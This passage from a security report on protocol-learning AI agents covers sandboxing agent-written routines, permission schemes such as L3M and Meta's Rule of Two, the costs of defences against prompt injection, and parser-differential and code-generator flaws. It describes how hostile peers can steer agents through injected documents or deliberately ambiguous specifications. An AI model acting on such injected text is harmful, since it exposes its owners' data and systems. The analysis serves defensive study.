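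Having a model write its plan before it reads anything untrusted also works poorly for negotiation. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that an agent in open conversation with another has to take some direction from it. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent must keep revising its plan as it learns more.

### Running the routine in a sandbox

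A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. An Agora routine needs very little access, since it takes in one string and returns another. Ordinary code that people have reviewed can do the rest of the work.

| | Alice's routine | Bob's routine |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A date and a location, then Bob's reply | Alice's message, then the forecast to put in the reply |
| What the sandbox should deny | Customer names, bookings, email, passwords, other files, the network | The database, passwords, other files, the network |
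| What reviewed code does instead | Sends the request to Bob's address and checks the returned fields | Checks the date and location, then looks up the forecast |

Under this arrangement, Bob's routine extracts a date and a location but never writes a database command. The reviewed code can use a parameterised query, which keeps the values separate from the command. Both routines also need limits on time and memory, because a faulty one could run forever.

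Agents often give added code far more access than it needs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examined agents similar to OpenClaw and found that add-ons inherit all of their agent's privileges. An add-on that needs only one configuration file can therefore read every file the agent can.

L3M avoids this by making each program that an agent writes declare the access it needs:

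1. The agent writes the program in Lean, which serves here as an ordinary programming language, and lists the kinds of access it will use.
2. L3M rejects forbidden constructions before it compiles the program, because compiling can itself run code.
3. The compiler checks that the program uses only the kinds of access on its list.
4. L3M compares the list with the agent's own permissions, and makes the program available only if they cover everything on it.
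5. Each time the program reads a file or contacts a website, it must present a token that states which folders or websites it may use. L3M checks the token again before acting.

A hostile document could influence what the program does with this access but could not add to it. Alice's agent would still need a separate, narrow set of permissions for writing and running the routine, because a program could otherwise use anything the agent can access.

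Eisenach and colleagues proved many of the individual checks correct, but they have not proved that a malicious program is harmless while L3M loads it. They also describe a stricter arrangement in which one agent writes and compiles code but cannot run it. A second agent runs that exact code without network access and can write only to an empty output folder.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to plan a deployment. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

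- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to read untrusted messages, use private data and send messages should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. An email assistant, for example, could read messages only from trusted senders, work without private data, or ask before sending anything.

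Alice's agent has all three properties if it reads Bob's document, handles bookings and sends warnings in the same session. The agent's owner could divide the work between two sessions. In one, the agent would negotiate with Bob and write the routine without access to any bookings. In the other, it would handle the bookings and warnings, and receive only checked forecasts. The owner would have to decide whether a checked forecast still counts as untrustworthy input.

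Dividing the sessions is not enough, because a routine outlasts the session that produced it. If the second session gave the routine access to the bookings when running it, Bob's text could still affect how it used them, so the routine would have to stay in its sandbox.

Meta warns that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also does not prevent ordinary mistakes or replace the practice of giving each program only the access it needs.

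### Costs in completed tasks, time and money

Several recent tests measured the drawbacks of these protections. *ToolFence* (2026) compared CaMeL with a lighter defence that calls a model for review only when an action departs from an approved plan. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested another system that analyses the flow of private information. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each.

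| Protection | Measure | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy checks | Banking tasks completed by GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Mean time per task | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | *ToolFence* |
| ToolFence | Mean time per task | 6.3 s | 10.3 s | *ToolFence* |
| PrivacyFlow | Mean time per sequence of steps | 406 s | 1,589 s | *PrivacyFlow* |
| No command line in L3M | Tasks solved within three attempts | 41.7% | 27.0% | Eisenach and colleagues |

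The LLMbda agent completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks with its checks on, so strict tracking does not have to halve an agent's usefulness. However, the margins of error are wide, and the agent relied partly on endorsement. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus model, it also completed 36 tasks with endorsement, but only 30 without it.

L3M's restricted agents had only tools whose effects the system could undo or whose reach the owner had limited in advance. They solved about two-thirds as many tasks as L3M agents with a command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks off, but Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M, so security does not account for the whole gap between the two systems.

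CaMeL also uses more tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for a typical task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL agent that operated a computer cost $5.40 for 17 tasks, or $18.37 with the most expensive extra check. A message converter adds less overhead, since each filter makes one short model call per turn and the program that checks the fields takes less than a millisecond.

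Agents that learn protocols could avoid paying most of these costs on every message. The expensive protections apply while a model reads the document and writes the routine. After that, the routine needs only a sandbox and checks on its fields. If protection tripled the set-up cost in Agora's weather example to $0.129, the agents would start saving money at the seventh exchange instead of the third ($0.129 ÷ $0.020 = 6.45). This estimate is rough and leaves out the engineers' time.

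That time may be the larger burden. The converter's lists for travel, housing and insurance had between 112 and 217 fields each. An LLMbda developer must label every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies similar tracking to agents that use web browsers, and requires website operators to label which parts of each page are untrusted or private.

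With good labels, SPIDES blocked every attack in a test with 28 specially built websites, even when the attacker could choose the output of any model that had read untrusted text. Depending on the model, agents still completed 67% to 86% of their tasks. They needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed that the person giving approval always recognised an unsafe request.

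### False values in permitted fields

None of these protections can verify whether Bob's forecast is true. If he reports "sunny" when he expects heavy rain, the word passes the converter and the routine handles it correctly. LLMbda can label the forecast as untrusted, but Alice's program has to endorse or ignore it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their converter may even make false data more convincing, because it removes pushy language that could have made the assistant suspicious. In their tests, about three-quarters of the attempts that still steered the assistant involved products or options that fitted the permitted fields but not the user's needs. The researchers suggest checking numbers against a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night.

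Containment still limits the damage a lie can do. A false forecast might spoil a tour, but it could not expose the customer list. Containment would protect a payment protocol much less, because an attacker might need only to put a wrong amount or account number in a valid field. The agent would need to confirm those details with someone other than the peer.

### Rules for each new domain

A converter needs a list of fields before the first message arrives. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model write the lists from past conversations with honest agents. In a small test with 24 attacks, rules based on a quarter of the usual data still held the success rate of each type of attack to 8.3% or less. But an agent that negotiates a protocol for a new task may have no past conversations. An owner who collected some and reviewed the resulting list would already have done much of the work of writing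 a standard.

Converters are therefore least useful where agents gain the most from negotiating a protocol. They also work less well for open-ended tasks such as writing code, because more fields have to contain free text. A sandbox depends less on the subject, because the same restrictions can apply to any routine that turns one string into another, whether it handles weather forecasts or hotel bookings. The reviewed code around the routine still has to suit the task.

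### Requests for new permissions

An agent that keeps learning protocols will sometimes need access it lacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group, lists changing permissions as an open problem. An owner could grant access for one task and withdraw it immediately afterwards, but this is inconvenient for daily tasks.

L3M reduces how often agents must ask for approval. A new program gets no access that its agent lacks. The agent can take actions without asking if L3M can undo them or the owner has already limited their reach. A second model reviews the remaining actions, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. In tests on command-line actions, the models still disagreed in 2.4% of reviewed cases. The reviews roughly doubled the number of model calls but did not noticeably change how many tasks the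 agents solved.

L3M cannot remove requests for new kinds of access. If Alice's agent learned a protocol for booking taxis, someone would still have to permit it to contact the taxi company and spend money. Alice could grant broad access in advance to avoid these requests, but a deceived agent could then use all of it.

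## Whether two agents with the same document read it the same way

The cases for negotiation and authentication both depend on the assumption that two agents with the same protocol document will interpret it the same way. A hash can show that Alice and Bob have identical text, but each uses a routine written by its own model, and the two routines may interpret the same message differently.

Agora relies on agents returning to natural language when a routine fails, but this helps only if one of them notices the failure. Two routines may implement the same document differently and both appear to work. LangSec's supporters expect such differences in any complicated format and would avoid them by keeping the format simple.

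A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same input differently. Many are harmless, but a differential becomes dangerous when one program checks a message and another acts on it, because the second may do something the first never approved. Four well-documented failures of older software followed this pattern.

### Website certificates

A website proves its identity with a certificate. To get one, its owner sends a request to a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to verify who controls a website. The authority checks the website's name and signs a certificate containing it. The browser compares that name with the address the user wants to visit. The authority and the browser must therefore read the same name from the same data.

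*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that programs sometimes found different website names in the same certificate. The format stored the website's name in a text field called the Common Name, and one certificate could contain several of these fields. Some programs used only the first, Firefox used the last, and Internet Explorer accepted all of them. A certificate authority could therefore check one name while a browser trusted another.

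The software library OpenSSL was part of the cause because it made the mistake easy. Its documentation showed programmers how to retrieve every Common Name, but a simpler function returned only the first. Kaminsky and colleagues found the simpler function in a series of open-source programs, and had not seen one that used it to go through the whole list.

According to Mozilla (2009), when a name contained an invalid character, most certificate authorities checked who owned one part of the name, while most browsers used a different part. An attacker could therefore obtain a certificate that worked for any website and use it to intercept bank transactions. Firefox also relied on certificates to protect its updates, so an attacker could have sent users a malicious update.

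Mozilla announced corrected versions of Firefox in August 2009. A more lasting fix was to stop using the Common Name to identify websites. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, November 2023), an internet standard, prohibits this use because the field is "essentially free-form text" and open to different interpretations. Programs should instead check a separate field designed for domain names. Agora's protocol documents are also free-form text, and the agents that read them have no such field to check.

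### Where one web request ends

Many websites have a proxy, a program that receives requests from users and forwards them to the main server. The proxy often sends requests from different users over one shared connection, so the proxy and the server must agree on where each request ends.

HTTP/1.1, a 1997 version of the web's basic protocol, has two ways to mark the end of a message. A sender can state the total length in advance, or send the content in chunks that each have their own length. IETF's *HTTP/1.1*, the protocol's 2022 standard, explains why some messages contained both. Early programs that sent chunks sometimes added an estimated total so that the receiver could display a progress bar. The designers accommodated them by having the chunks override the total instead of prohibiting the combination. A server too old to support chunks might still use the total to find the end of the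 message.

If the proxy and the server use different lengths for the same request, the server may treat the end of that request as the start of another. Attackers exploit this in "request smuggling" to get a request past the proxy's normal checks. The server may also send one user's private data to another, or the proxy may store the wrong page and show it to later visitors.

The standard now prohibits senders from including both a stated total length and chunk lengths in the same request. A server that receives both may reject the request or use the chunk lengths, but either way it must then close the connection. A proxy that forwards the request must first remove the stated total.

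These rules have reduced the ambiguity but not ended it. *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) notes that HTTP/1.1 has a formal grammar, but in most cases only senders must follow it. Receivers can usually interpret a malformed message as they like. The researchers sent the same requests to many servers and proxies and compared the results. They report substantial differences between nearly all pairs of HTTP/1.1 programs. They also reported more than 100 bugs. Developers had fixed 68 of these, and the researchers considered 39 exploitable.

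Kallus and colleagues also describe a bug that appears harmless today. Many servers accept an incorrect line ending, but an attacker could exploit this only through a proxy with a matching fault, and the researchers knew of no such proxy. If someone wrote one, the bug would become dangerous without any change to the server. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a parser is safe by examining it alone, and an agent that connects to unfamiliar peers will rarely know what software they run.

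PortSwigger, a company that sells web-security software, argues that developers cannot solve the problem by fixing one program at a time. *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Matykiewicz, 2025) reports that the company's researchers earned more than $200,000 in rewards in two weeks for finding request-smuggling flaws. PortSwigger recommends using the newer HTTP/2 between the proxy and the server because it leaves very little doubt about a message's length. However, when the company's *The Desync Endgame Begins* appeared, several major suppliers, including nginx and Akamai, did not support HTTP/2 on that connection. PortSwigger has a commercial interest, but the academic results also show that such disagreements are common.

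### Signed files with two readings

A digital signature does not prevent these failures. Android apps arrive in ZIP files, and a signature is supposed to show that nobody has changed the app. But a ZIP file can contain two entries with the same name. According to *CVE-2013-4787* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Android probably checked one entry and installed the other. In Android versions 1.6 to 4.2, this flaw let an attacker add code to an app without invalidating its signature.

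*APK duplicate file* (2013) credits Jeff Forristal of Bluebox Security with the discovery and dates the patch to February 2013 and the public report to July. The patch made Android reject packages with duplicate names.

A similar flaw affected website logins in 2025. Many organisations use SAML, a standard that lets employees log in to several websites with one account. An identity service signs a message that names the user, written in XML, a text format that stores data in nested, labelled parts. The website checks the signature before logging that person in.

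ruby-saml, a library that websites use for this check, read each message with two different XML parsers. As GitHub Security Lab explains, the library used them for different tasks, and they could build entirely different structures from the same message. The library could therefore verify the signature on one part of a message and take the user's identity from another. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, an attacker who had one valid signature from an organisation could log in as any of its users. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0, as listed in NVD's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025).

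Both ruby-saml parsers ran inside one library, so even a single program can read the same document in two ways. An Agora agent could have the same problem when it switches from its model to a routine, since the two may interpret the document differently. If the model then reviews the routine's work, it may approve an action that the routine did not take.

### JSON and the MCP software for Go

Agora, MCP and A2A all use JSON. JSON is simpler than the certificate format or XML, but its standard leaves some decisions to each parser. The standard recommends, but does not require, that each name in an object appear only once. If a name appears twice, one parser may keep the first value, another the last, and a third may reject the message. The standard also sets no limit on the size of numbers, so some programs round very long ones, which could change an account number.

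A flaw in MCP's official software for the Go programming language meant that it could read a message differently from other programs. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, which requires exact field names, but the software used Go's standard JSON library, which ignores capitalization when it matches names. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896*, published in February 2026, warns that a malicious peer may have been able to send messages that the software accepted but that a program inspecting the traffic read differently. The developers switched to a stricter parser in version 1.3.1. GitHub rated the severity 7.0 out of 10, and the advisory reports no attacks.

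The programmers had used their language's normal JSON library, and a model writing a routine in Go would probably do the same. More generally, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that widely used parsers in agent software handle some inputs differently from one another.

### Two correct weather routines

Two agents can also extract exactly the same text from a message and disagree about what it means. Suppose Alice and Bob's weather protocol sets the fields, formats and units but says nothing more about what the fields mean. Two programmers, or two models, could write these routines for Bob:

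| What the document leaves open | Routine A | Routine B |
|---|---|---|
| Which London? | London, England, because it has more people | London, Ontario, because Canada comes first in an alphabetical list |
| When does 27 September begin and end? | At midnight local time | At midnight UTC, the world's reference time |
| What should Bob send if he has no rainfall figure? | null, JSON's marker for an empty value | 0 |

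Both routines follow the document, but routine B sends Alice a forecast for the wrong continent. Alice could make her request clearer by writing "London, England", but the time zone could still cause an error. In September, clocks in London are one hour ahead of UTC. Suppose the only rain is 12 mm that falls from 00:15 to 00:45 on 28 September, London time. In UTC, that is 23:15 to 23:45 on 27 September. For 27 September, routine A reports no rain and routine B reports 12 mm.

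The error grows with a city's offset from UTC. Tokyo is nine hours ahead, so routine B's forecast for 27 September covers 9 a.m. that day to 9 a.m. the next. It would miss a storm at 8 a.m. on the day of a tour.

A missing figure could do more harm. If Bob sends 0, Alice's routine will treat the day as dry and warn nobody. If he sends null, her routine might stop with an error or treat the empty value as zero, depending on how her model wrote it.

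LangSec's checks would not catch any of this, because every message fits the grammar. Agora's return to plain language would not help either, since neither side reports a failure, and Alice might not discover the mismatch until her customers got wet.

Better wording could fix all three problems. The document could require coordinates instead of a city name, define the date by local time at those coordinates, require null for any missing value, and forbid the receiver from treating null as zero. But the document would still not specify whether the temperature is the day's average or its maximum. Authors can resolve only the ambiguities they notice, and many are easy to miss in a word as familiar as "temperature".

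A hostile peer may leave parts of a protocol document ambiguous on purpose. In a payment protocol, for example, a field called "price" might or might not include tax. The peer could later choose whichever meaning benefits it, and every hash and signature would still be valid. The other agent's owner would find it hard to prove that the ambiguity was deliberate.

### Whether models agree more often than programmers

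Language models may resolve some ambiguities better than traditional software. A model that knows Alice sells tours in England will probably take "London" to mean the city in England. Two agents that run the same model may also tend to make the same assumptions. But these could hide gaps in the document until a peer with a different model starts to use it.

The Agora demonstration with 100 agents is somewhat encouraging because models from three companies evidently agreed on what the documents meant well enough to handle ordinary requests. However, one team wrote all the prompts, so the agents had much more in common than strangers would. A count of failed queries might also omit cases where an agent gave a plausible answer about the wrong day.

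Lee's bargaining agents were more like strangers, but he could not check how well they followed their notations. Neither experiment shows how often two models would write conflicting routines from the same document. A direct test would give one document to several models separately and run the resulting routines on the same unusual inputs, much as Kallus and colleagues did with web servers.

### What agent protocols do about meaning

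*Beyond Message Passing* examines how 18 agent protocols deal with meaning. It gives the example of a customer who asks a travel agent to book a flight to Springfield. A human agent would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts. Most of the protocols can deliver the request and check its format, but they give agents no standard way to ask that question.

The survey rates each protocol on three kinds of support for shared meaning. Its ratings for the four systems discussed most here are:

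| System | Asking for clarification | Keeping a shared context | Verifying that a result matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| A2A | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
| Agora | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| ANP | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |

An MCP server can describe a flight-booking tool's inputs in detail, such as a required date and airport code. The server and the agent may still mean different things by a booking, such as whether it includes payment. Developers handle these differences in meaning in prompts and connecting code, which vary between systems.

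These ratings come mainly from official specifications, so they reflect what a protocol supports, not how well agents use it. ANP's low rating for clarification is surprising, because its agents can exchange counter-proposals during negotiation. Agora's high ratings apply best when models, rather than routines, are handling the conversation. A routine can return the question of which London Alice means only if its author included that question as a possible reply.

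Agent languages of the 1990s, such as KQML, relied on shared vocabularies in which people had formally defined every concept in advance. The survey attributes the limited use of these languages partly to the work of building and maintaining the vocabularies. Agora avoids this work by using plain language, but each document depends on definitions that its author may never have written down.

*Beyond Message Passing* recommends a middle course, in which protocols specify details such as units, permitted values and time zones. Software could then convert one agent's terms into another's. When a conversion is ambiguous, it could request clarification or refer the question to a person. This would help with the weather forecast's date, but someone would still have to recognise that "London" was ambiguous before the software could request clarification.

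### One permitted form for each message

One remedy for parser differentials is a canonical form, a rule that allows exactly one way to write each value. A canonical format for weather requests might fix the order of the fields, forbid extra spaces and ban repeated names. Two different strings could then never represent the same request, so any signature or hash of a given request would always cover the same characters.

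The certificate system already had such a rule. Certificates were supposed to use a strict encoding called DER, but Kaminsky and colleagues found that real programs accepted a much looser one. Most programs nearly followed the strict rules when writing data but ignored them when reading it, in line with Postel's advice. Sassaman and colleagues argue that this tolerance let programs interpret the same data differently. A canonical form therefore works only if receivers reject everything else.

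Converting an ambiguous message into canonical form can hide the ambiguity. A2A software converts an agent card this way before checking its signature. If a card contained the same name twice and the converter kept only one copy, later checks would miss the repetition. The software should look for repeated names before converting the card and reject any card that has them.

Rejecting all malformed messages would also block honest programs that send them, so the HTTP/1.1 standard still lets servers process a request with two lengths, as long as they close the connection afterwards. Agents writing a new protocol have no old software to support, so they can be strict from the start. CBCL, for example, rejects any message outside its grammar.

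Strict rules don't resolve differences of meaning, because a value such as "London" or 2024-09-27 can be in canonical form and still be read in two ways. For these fields, the equivalent remedy is for Bob to refuse to guess. His routine could return an error that lists both Londons and let Alice's agent choose.

### Parsing a message once

Another remedy is to have one parser read the message and pass its result to every other part of the system. If ruby-saml had checked the signature and found the user's name in the same parsed structure, a disagreement between parsers could not have affected the result. A proxy does something similar when it removes the conflicting length from a request, leaving the server only one length to read.

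This works well with running Bob's routine in a sandbox, as long as the database lookup uses the same values that the reviewed code checked. If a separate monitor approved Alice's original message and the routine then parsed it again, the routine could again act on a different reading from the one the monitor checked.

Parsing a document only once works within a system that has a single owner. Alice and Bob have different owners and exchange strings, so each must parse what the other sends. They could both use the same parser, which would remove most disagreements about form, but any bug in it would then affect both. They would also have to agree on the version, since an update could make one copy stricter than the other, as happened with MCP's Go software.

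Even if Bob's system uses a single parser, its parts could interpret the same value differently. They could all receive the same correctly parsed date but apply different time zones. The parser could reduce this risk by converting the date into an exact start and end time before passing it on. This would help Alice only if the protocol document defined the date in the same way.

### Shared test cases

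Test cases can expose both kinds of disagreement. Sassaman and colleagues recommend comparing the structures that different programs build from the same input, and would require this in the security analysis of any system with several communicating parts. Kallus and colleagues showed that the approach finds real bugs, including some in popular servers that earlier researchers had tested.

They also had to separate important differences from trivial ones. They ignored cases where the standard permits more than one response, and looked for differences that would remain after the tidying proxies usually do. Agents would find this harder with a plain-language document, which often does not make clear which differences it permits.

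The best time to test is before the routines go into use. ANP's joint testing step could include such cases, and a CBCL dialect already comes with a worked example. A reviewer who signs a protocol document could publish test cases and their correct answers with it, and sign them together. Every agent could then run its routine on the same cases, even if it had never dealt with the document's author.

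Passing the tests proves only that the agents agree on the cases tested. Routines A and B would give the same answer to a request for Paris on a day of steady rain. A request for London, a shower just after midnight and a missing rainfall figure would each reveal a difference. Someone has to think of including these cases, and a hostile author who left a term vague on purpose has good reason to leave them out.

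## Whether turning a specification into code makes an agent safer

A routine has security advantages over a model because no message can persuade it and it is easier to test. Alice's owner can also read the routine's code, scan it for known mistakes and repeat the same tests after every change.

But a routine is also new code that handles untrusted input, and such code has a poor security record. A model can write it within minutes from a hostile peer's specification, and the agent may run it without anyone reading it. Its fixed behaviour also helps an attacker, because a message that triggers a bug once will normally trigger it every time.

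### Bugs in code that reads messages

Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library that many websites use. One computer could send another a short message to check that their connection still worked, and the other would send the same text back. A field in the message stated the length of the text, and OpenSSL copied that many bytes into the reply without checking how many had arrived. If the stated length was too high, the reply also contained up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

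The corrected software discards a message unless:

1 + 2 + *p* + 16 ≤ *r*

Here *p* is the stated length of the text and *r* is the number of bytes that arrived. The other numbers allow for the message type, the length field and the minimum padding. The standard for this feature already required programmers to discard messages whose stated length was too large, and one of its authors had written the OpenSSL code. Even so, the bug remained in released versions for two years. Alice and Bob's weather document gives a programmer less help than that standard, because it sets no maximum length for a location.

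Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability, came from treating data as a command. Many Java programs use a library called Log4j to record events. If the recorded text contained a certain kind of expression, Log4j replaced the expression with a value it looked up, sometimes on another computer. Programs often record text from strangers, such as a name typed into a form, so a stranger could make a server fetch and run code. The first fix was incomplete, but a later version removed these lookups from recorded text and turned off the dangerous type of remote lookup by default.

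The choice of programming language prevents only some of these bugs. OpenSSL, which is written in C, read past the end of its data, and Python and Java normally prevent that. But Log4j was written in Java, and a Python routine that builds a database command from Alice's message could have the same kind of flaw.

In a survey from Dartmouth College, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021), in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, sorted ten input-handling flaws from 2020 by their root causes. Each has an equivalent that could appear in Bob's routine:

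| Root cause | Case from 2020 | Equivalent in Bob's routine |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts on invalid input | Network software in hundreds of millions of devices trusted a false length field | It looks up a forecast for 31 February |
| The input is valid, but the program cannot handle it | A valid picture, used as wallpaper, made some Android phones restart endlessly | It crashes on a very long place name that the document permits |
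| The program builds inconsistent data internally | Network software stored one packet's length in two ways that did not match | It stores a count of forecasts that does not match its list |
| Two programs read the input differently | Apple's iOS had at least four XML parsers, which disagreed about comments | The date it checks differs from the date it looks up |

The largest group, with five cases, involved valid input that the program could not handle, and the CrowdStrike failure was similar. In one of the five, a development kit for Snapdragon phone chips generated the faulty code. The code stored lengths as one type of number and tested them as another, so a very large length could pass the test. A mistake in a generator can recur in every program it produces.

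A recognizer would not stop these attacks, because the messages belong to the language it accepts. Ali and colleagues recommend either repairing the program or narrowing the language to what the program can handle. They add that LangSec does not prevent some memory and arithmetic bugs when the input is valid. They also knew of few developers who had adopted LangSec.

### Code generators that trusted the description

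Programs that turn an interface description into code are much older than AI agents. A company publishes a file listing the requests its service accepts, often in the OpenAPI format (formerly Swagger). A generator reads the file and writes code for calling the service. An Agora agent does something similar with a protocol document, except that a model writes the code.

In 2016, Scott Davis of the security company Rapid7 found a serious flaw in one such generator, Swagger Codegen. According to Rapid7's *Remote Code Execution via Swagger Parameter Injection (CVE-2016-5641)* (2016), the generator copied text such as titles and descriptions into the new program without preventing it from being treated as code. A hostile description could therefore add working code to the client. The fix was to escape the text, or rewrite any characters that the programming language would otherwise treat as code.

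Swagger (2016) said the fault was in the generator, not the description format, and merged a fix that Davis had written. Snyk (2016), another security company, lists every version before 2.2.0 as vulnerable. Rapid7 also warned about online services that generated code from these files and ran it automatically, which is very close to what a protocol-learning agent does.

Checking a description first was not always safe either. *CVE-2017-1000207* (2017), an entry in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that a hostile description could run code when Swagger's software parsed it, even if the user had only asked the software to validate the file.

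Generators still had flaws of this kind ten years later. Orval, which writes clients in TypeScript, had at least nine in 2026:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-22785* (2026) describes the first, in which Orval copied summary text unchecked into code for MCP servers.
- Eight days later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-23947* (2026) reported a similar flaw in a part of Orval that the first fix had missed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25141* then reported that the second fix was incomplete.
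- NVD's *CVE-2026-24132* (2026) describes another in the mock files that Orval generates for testing.
- In August, advisories described at least five more, all fixed in version 8.21.0. The generator had trusted web paths, field names and default values, as in OSV's *CVE-2026-62681* (2026).

Some of the August flaws took effect very early. OSV's *CVE-2026-71866* (2026) describes one in which hostile code ran as soon as a program loaded the generated file, before it called any function. An agent that loaded a new routine to test it would run such code before the test began, so the sandbox has to be in place before the agent loads the routine.

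Orval's next release also stops descriptions from referring to outside files unless the user has explicitly allowed them, according to NewReleases' *github orval-labs/orval v8.22.0*. An owner could set the same rule for protocol documents that refer to other documents.

Microsoft's generator, Kiota, needed fixes for three flaws within about four months. In April, GitLab's *Kiota* (2026) reported that Kiota wrote several kinds of value into code without escaping them. In July, NVD's *CVE-2026-59860* (2026) reported a similar problem with descriptions that Kiota placed in code comments. The third flaw came from a convenience feature that let the service provider choose names for the generated client. Kiota used those names without checking them, and GitLab's *Microsoft Kiota* (2026) notes that the earlier fixes had not covered them. An attacker could also make Kiota write a file outside the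 folder the user had chosen.

datamodel-code-generator, a tool that writes Python data structures, trusted descriptions to specify which other code to import. Version 0.64.0 fixed this, according to *CVE-2026-55415* (2026), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

These advisories assume protections that an agent may not have. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41134* (2026) says that Kiota's April flaw could in practice be exploited only through a description from an untrusted source. A developer who calls a well-known company's service can usually avoid such sources, but an agent that learns protocols from strangers uses them routinely. The Go generator oapi-codegen had a similar flaw in July 2026. GitLab's *oapi-codegen* (2026) notes that an attack would succeed only if someone reviewing the generated code missed it. It advises people to review all generated code before running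 it, but nobody reviewed the routines in Agora's demonstrations.

Updating a generator also does not repair the code it has already written. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-41134* therefore advises Kiota users to regenerate all their clients after the update. To do the same, an agent's owner would need a record of which model wrote each routine and from which document.

Traditional code generators are an imperfect comparison for language models. A traditional generator copies text into fixed places in a template, so its developers can find each place and escape the text there. A model may leave out a suspicious description, or escape it correctly without being told to. But any sentence in the document might influence the code the model writes, and correcting a template would not prevent that.

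### A login address from a hostile server

Connection details can be dangerous even when an agent generates no code. The program mcp-remote connects AI applications to MCP servers on other computers. If a server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that page in the user's browser.

JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains that the program passed this address, without checking it, to software that could start other programs as well as open web pages. A hostile server could therefore send an address that ran commands on a Windows computer. JFrog showed that an attacker could also start programs on macOS and Linux, but with less control over them.

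JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog also advised users to connect only to trusted servers, and only over HTTPS, because someone on the local network could tamper with an unencrypted connection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation on the day the flaw became public, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025).

The harm could occur while the two programs were still connecting, before a model had read any tool description, so careful review of specifications would not have helped. The download addresses in Agora messages also come from the peer, so the code that fetches documents should accept only ordinary HTTPS addresses.

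### How often models write insecure code

Current coding agents usually write code that works, but they often leave out security checks that nobody requested. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. An agent had to write a function, a file or a larger part of a program from a specification that described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

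The six models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Their code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on this combined measure. For every model, at least 65% of working programs failed the security tests. This limit comes from dividing the highest combined score by the lowest rate of working code (25.1 ÷ 73.6 = 34%), which gives the largest share of working programs that could have been secure.

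These rates probably overstate the risk for a simple weather routine. Every task included a chance to repeat a known vulnerability, and the researchers favoured public cases with large, complicated fixes. A routine with two short fields can go wrong in fewer ways.

Some of Wu and colleagues' detailed findings are still worrying. Giving an agent less code to write did not make the result more secure, and neither did letting it take more turns. Agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy the specification left unstated. Protocol documents often omit these policies, such as who may request which records.

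*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks in five languages, with 100 answers per task from each model, or 380,800 programs in total. In every family, the newest models wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest, but every family still produced some working code that was insecure. Smaller models were usually less secure than larger ones in the same family.

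Two common weaknesses are especially relevant to message handling. Most models still let line breaks from outside text into log files, where an attacker could use them to forge entries, and into HTTP headers, where they can let an attacker control other parts of the reply. The newest proprietary models also made some memory and arithmetic errors that earlier versions avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat security checks whenever they change models, and to put secure functions in the model's context because models tend to follow what they see there.

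*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that coding agents can write much less secure code when the existing code is insecure. If an agent gives its model an old routine as an example, the model may therefore copy that routine's bugs into the new one.

Adding a warning to the request may not be enough to make the code secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a benchmark called SusVibes, in which most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. In BaxBench, another benchmark it describes, attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs.

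Giving the model less code to write is likely to help more. For example, a well-tested JSON library could handle parsing, and reviewed code could handle the database lookup. The benchmarks did not test this arrangement or the effect of a specification written by an attacker.

### What joint tests can show

The two agents agree on the data used in ANP's joint testing. Chang and colleagues discuss security but do not address bugs in generated code or test data from a hostile peer.

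Agreed sample cases are like the functional tests in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where most of the code that passed was insecure. Code with the Heartbleed bug would also have passed every test in which the message stated its true length.

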